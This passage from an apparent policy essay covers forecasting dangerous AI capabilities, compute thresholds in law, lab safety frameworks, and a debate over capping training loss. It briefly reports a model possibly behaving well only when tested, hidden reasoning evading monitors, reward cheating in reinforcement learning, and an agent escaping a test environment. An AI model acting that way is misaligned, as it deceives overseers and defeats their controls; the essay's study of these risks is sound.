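A speed-up partway through is worse. Suppose the planner trusts the seven-month doubling time and waits the six months it allows, and then horizons start to double every four months. The remaining 2.1 doublings will take less than nine months, so the safeguard will be more than six months late.

A planner doesn't have to decide which trend is right. Starting too early wastes money and starting too late leaves people unprotected, so the best start date depends on how costly each mistake is. If both costs grow steadily with time, then:

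acceptable chance of being late = cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

If having a safeguard a month late is nine times as bad as having it a month early, it should be ready by the date at which there is a 10% chance that the capability has arrived. That can be much earlier than the median date. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the two dates were 20 years apart for machines outperforming human workers at every task.

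### What current rules use

Laws mostly base their thresholds on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Compute is easy to forecast because developers choose it in advance. The EU's law makes use of this by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

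Compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, though. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. A LessWrong user points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

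Realistic efficiency gains can have this effect. With a 6.7-fold gain like Marin's, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match an older run of 10²⁶ FLOP but would fall below California's threshold.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish accepts that this may affect Anthropic more than its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic's training is more efficient. The restriction to large developers matters because Marin's biggest run already used a quarter of that compute. If its runs grew fivefold a year, Marin would pass the threshold in ten months with a model far behind the frontier.

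AI companies base their safety frameworks on particular dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities, such as helping beginners create biological weapons, would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. The frameworks also cover how and when the companies will test for these capabilities.

Early versions of three AI companies' safety frameworks set testing intervals partly in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for them after a fourfold increase or six months of improvements made after training. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at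 every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve, those increases take 5, 10 and 13 months. Better methods shorten the intervals. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

Some of these documents also called for forecasts. Anthropic's 2024 policy required an informal forecast of whether further training and better use of a model would change its test results before the next full round of testing. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to research trends in dangerous capabilities, because strong safeguards take time to build.

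The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and other people's forecasts. They must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties, which may be more useful than the date because this kind of date is the hardest to forecast.

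Companies also use aggregate measures under their frameworks. Anthropic included the AECI, its version of the Epoch index, in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### Planning by aggregate trends

The strongest argument for planning around aggregate trends is that many slow preparations don't depend on which danger comes first. A government that wants to inspect AI companies has to pass laws, hire specialists and arrange access, whether the first serious threat is a cyberattack or a pathogen. Recent forecasts of aggregates have also been off by months rather than years. Aggregates can also cover dangers that nobody has thought to write a forecasting question about.

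The main problem is that one change of pace affects the whole plan. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the top ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. A threshold two years away under the old trend would have arrived in less than 13 months.

Planners can respond by assuming the fastest plausible pace. In the earlier example, someone who assumed a doubling every four months when the real figure was seven would start the safeguard nine months too early. That seems tolerable for laws and training programmes. It's a much bigger problem for a company that pauses a product for nine months, or for a safeguard that will be out of date by the time anyone needs it.

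Planners also need to know at what point on the trend a dangerous capability will appear, and the record of past forecasts is little help with that. If time horizons double every four months and the capability appears at eight hours instead of 16, it arrives four months early, even if the trend forecast was perfect. For an unfamiliar danger, the estimated threshold could be wrong by several doublings.

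### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies use an aggregate measure to decide when to stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist argued that developers should compare their models' training loss and agree on common limits. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a specific milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI.

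Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, and loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

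Loss is attractive for safety plans because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and might give early warning of abilities that no test has looked for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage, and can often predict it before training begins. Anthropic's internal models from September and November 2026 had losses of 0.231 and 0.225, a difference of 2.6%, so a company could usually tell from a forecast accurate to 1% that its next run will cross a limit.

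We can know that a model will cross a limit without knowing what it will be able to do. Pachocki gave OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. In November, OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Another improvement of similar size would almost reach that range.

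This kind of forecast is a useful warning to prepare, but it isn't specific enough to show which safeguard to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. He compared OpenAI's losses with the same models' scores on the AECI:

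| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points, or about a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year, while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

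The history of OpenAI's models supports him. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. Someone tracking only loss would have had no warning of reasoning models, the biggest change in that period. In 2026, by contrast, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss was falling four to ten times as fast as before, but progress on the ECI hadn't sped up nearly as much. Some of this could be measurement error, since OpenAI acknowledged that it had only a small amount of held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact.

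Anthropic's figures also show that loss is hard to convert into capability. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.006 and the index rose by only 2.0 points. The first gain was about seven times as large per unit of loss, although rounding makes the exact ratio uncertain.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change the last stage of pretraining, train the model to do something other than predict the next token, or use training text in a different format from the test text. These changes don't have to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To get a worse score on a capability index, by contrast, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie.

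Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, give a more extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model's perplexity would then be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether another unusual training objective was a trick or a genuine improvement.

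The third objection is about safety. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan reported misalignment scores for four models that had gone through the same later training. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing when it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during tests. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a stronger pretrained model can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Both companies have seen some evidence of this.

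These objections are stronger against using loss as the only limit than against using it at all. Larsen and colleagues think a limit would help, though less than other proposals, and would want an outside body to judge compliance. They worry most that researchers will keep finding better training methods that the limit stops anyone from using, and that progress could then jump when someone lifts or breaks the limit.

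An estimate from open models suggests how much extra time a limit might give. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared reasoning models with the same pretraining loss and found that their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the record for open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). In the warning-time example, if the danger tracked the index, slowing progress to 52% of its earlier rate would delay reaching the threshold from 12 months to 23 (range 16 to 34). A safeguard that takes 15 months to prepare would then be ready in time. However, the estimate comes from a period without limits, and companies facing one would have much more reason to improve later training.

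Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. That seems a better use of the forecasting record, because a company can treat a loss forecast as a signal to prepare its tests, then run them to find out whether the new model is dangerous.

### Forecasting one danger at a time

A planner can't use an index of overall AI capability to choose between DNA screening and protecting power stations. This is the best reason to ask experts about particular dangers, even though their predicted dates have been inaccurate.

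Their forecasts may still be good enough for planning if planners also prepare for outcomes the forecasters thought unlikely. Planners who prepared for everything that domain experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought at least 10% likely would have been ready for all three of its AI benchmark results, but not for olympiad gold, which the experts put just below 10%. Using the superforecasters' probabilities with the same cutoff, they would have been unprepared for the results on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad. The AI Digest respondents' forecast for OpenAI's weapons threshold was poor, but it was high enough to justify preparing.

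The rule produces many false alarms. If forecasters are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the dangers they rate at 10% won't arrive by the forecast date. That is acceptable when preparing takes few resources or when being late would be catastrophic, but nobody has the resources to put every safeguard in place at such odds.

Forecasts could also be more useful if they predicted the result of a specified experiment instead of what a company will declare. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

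Such an experiment needs many people. If 20% of 50 unaided novices succeed and 40% of another 50 succeed with a model, the 20-point difference has a standard error of nine points, so the true effect could be almost zero or close to 40 points. With 200 people in each group, the standard error falls to 4.5 points. Scoring each step separately would give more information from the same people, and might reveal progress before anyone completes the whole sequence.

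Even good tests may not give enough warning. Snell and colleagues' finetuning method gave the equivalent of at most 11 months' warning, which is too short for the 15-month safeguard. Pimpale and colleagues forecast general progress first, then used it to predict when models would reach particular scores on agent tests, so their dates combine errors in the overall trend with errors for the particular test.

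Expert panels also can't forecast a danger that nobody has thought of. They are much more useful for deciding which safeguards deserve work now than for deciding how long that work can wait.

### Measuring often and keeping a margin

If nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive, companies could test their models often and act well before the results reach a dangerous level. Testing an existing model doesn't depend on anyone's theory of AI progress, so a company that measures a surprising jump can respond even if every forecaster missed it.

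Outsiders need access to unreleased models for this to work. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the AECI, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. That gap is about three months of progress at the 29 points a year that METR measured for Anthropic. A regulator who tested only released models would lose those three months of warning. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving embedded outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, according to 机器之心.

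Some dangers also depend on how companies use their models internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research its models do, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These measurements would help outsiders notice an acceleration in AI development sooner than they could from benchmark scores alone.

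A company can gain warning time by pausing after it takes a measurement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that labs keep a new internal model out of AI research for a set number of days while they test it. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In the warning-time example, a six-week delay would cover about half of the three-month gap, but it couldn't replace a safeguard that takes over a year to build. A company that waits for a bad result before pausing also risks discovering a danger through an accident. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 only after an agent escaped from a test environment.

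The hardest part is setting the margin. Suppose a company tests every three months and horizons double every four. The latest model's horizon could then be 1.7 times what the last test showed. The measurement could also be too low. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 2.3 times its central estimate. Multiplying the two gives a margin of 3.9. For a threshold of 16 hours, the company should therefore switch on the safeguard when it measures about four hours, assuming it can do so immediately.

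For a safeguard that takes 15 months to build, the margin becomes 52, and work must start when the measured horizon is about 18 minutes. Models had passed that level by early 2025. With seven-month doublings, the margin would be only 14, so choosing a margin still requires a forecast of the trend. Frequent testing can replace forecasts for a filter that engineers can switch on in a day, but not for a new inspection agency.

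Reducing the build time helps under either trend. If the company did half of the 15-month job in advance, it could wait to start the rest until it measured a horizon of about 68 minutes instead of 18, even with four-month doublings. For slow safeguards, drafting the rules and training the inspectors early may be worth more than a better forecast.
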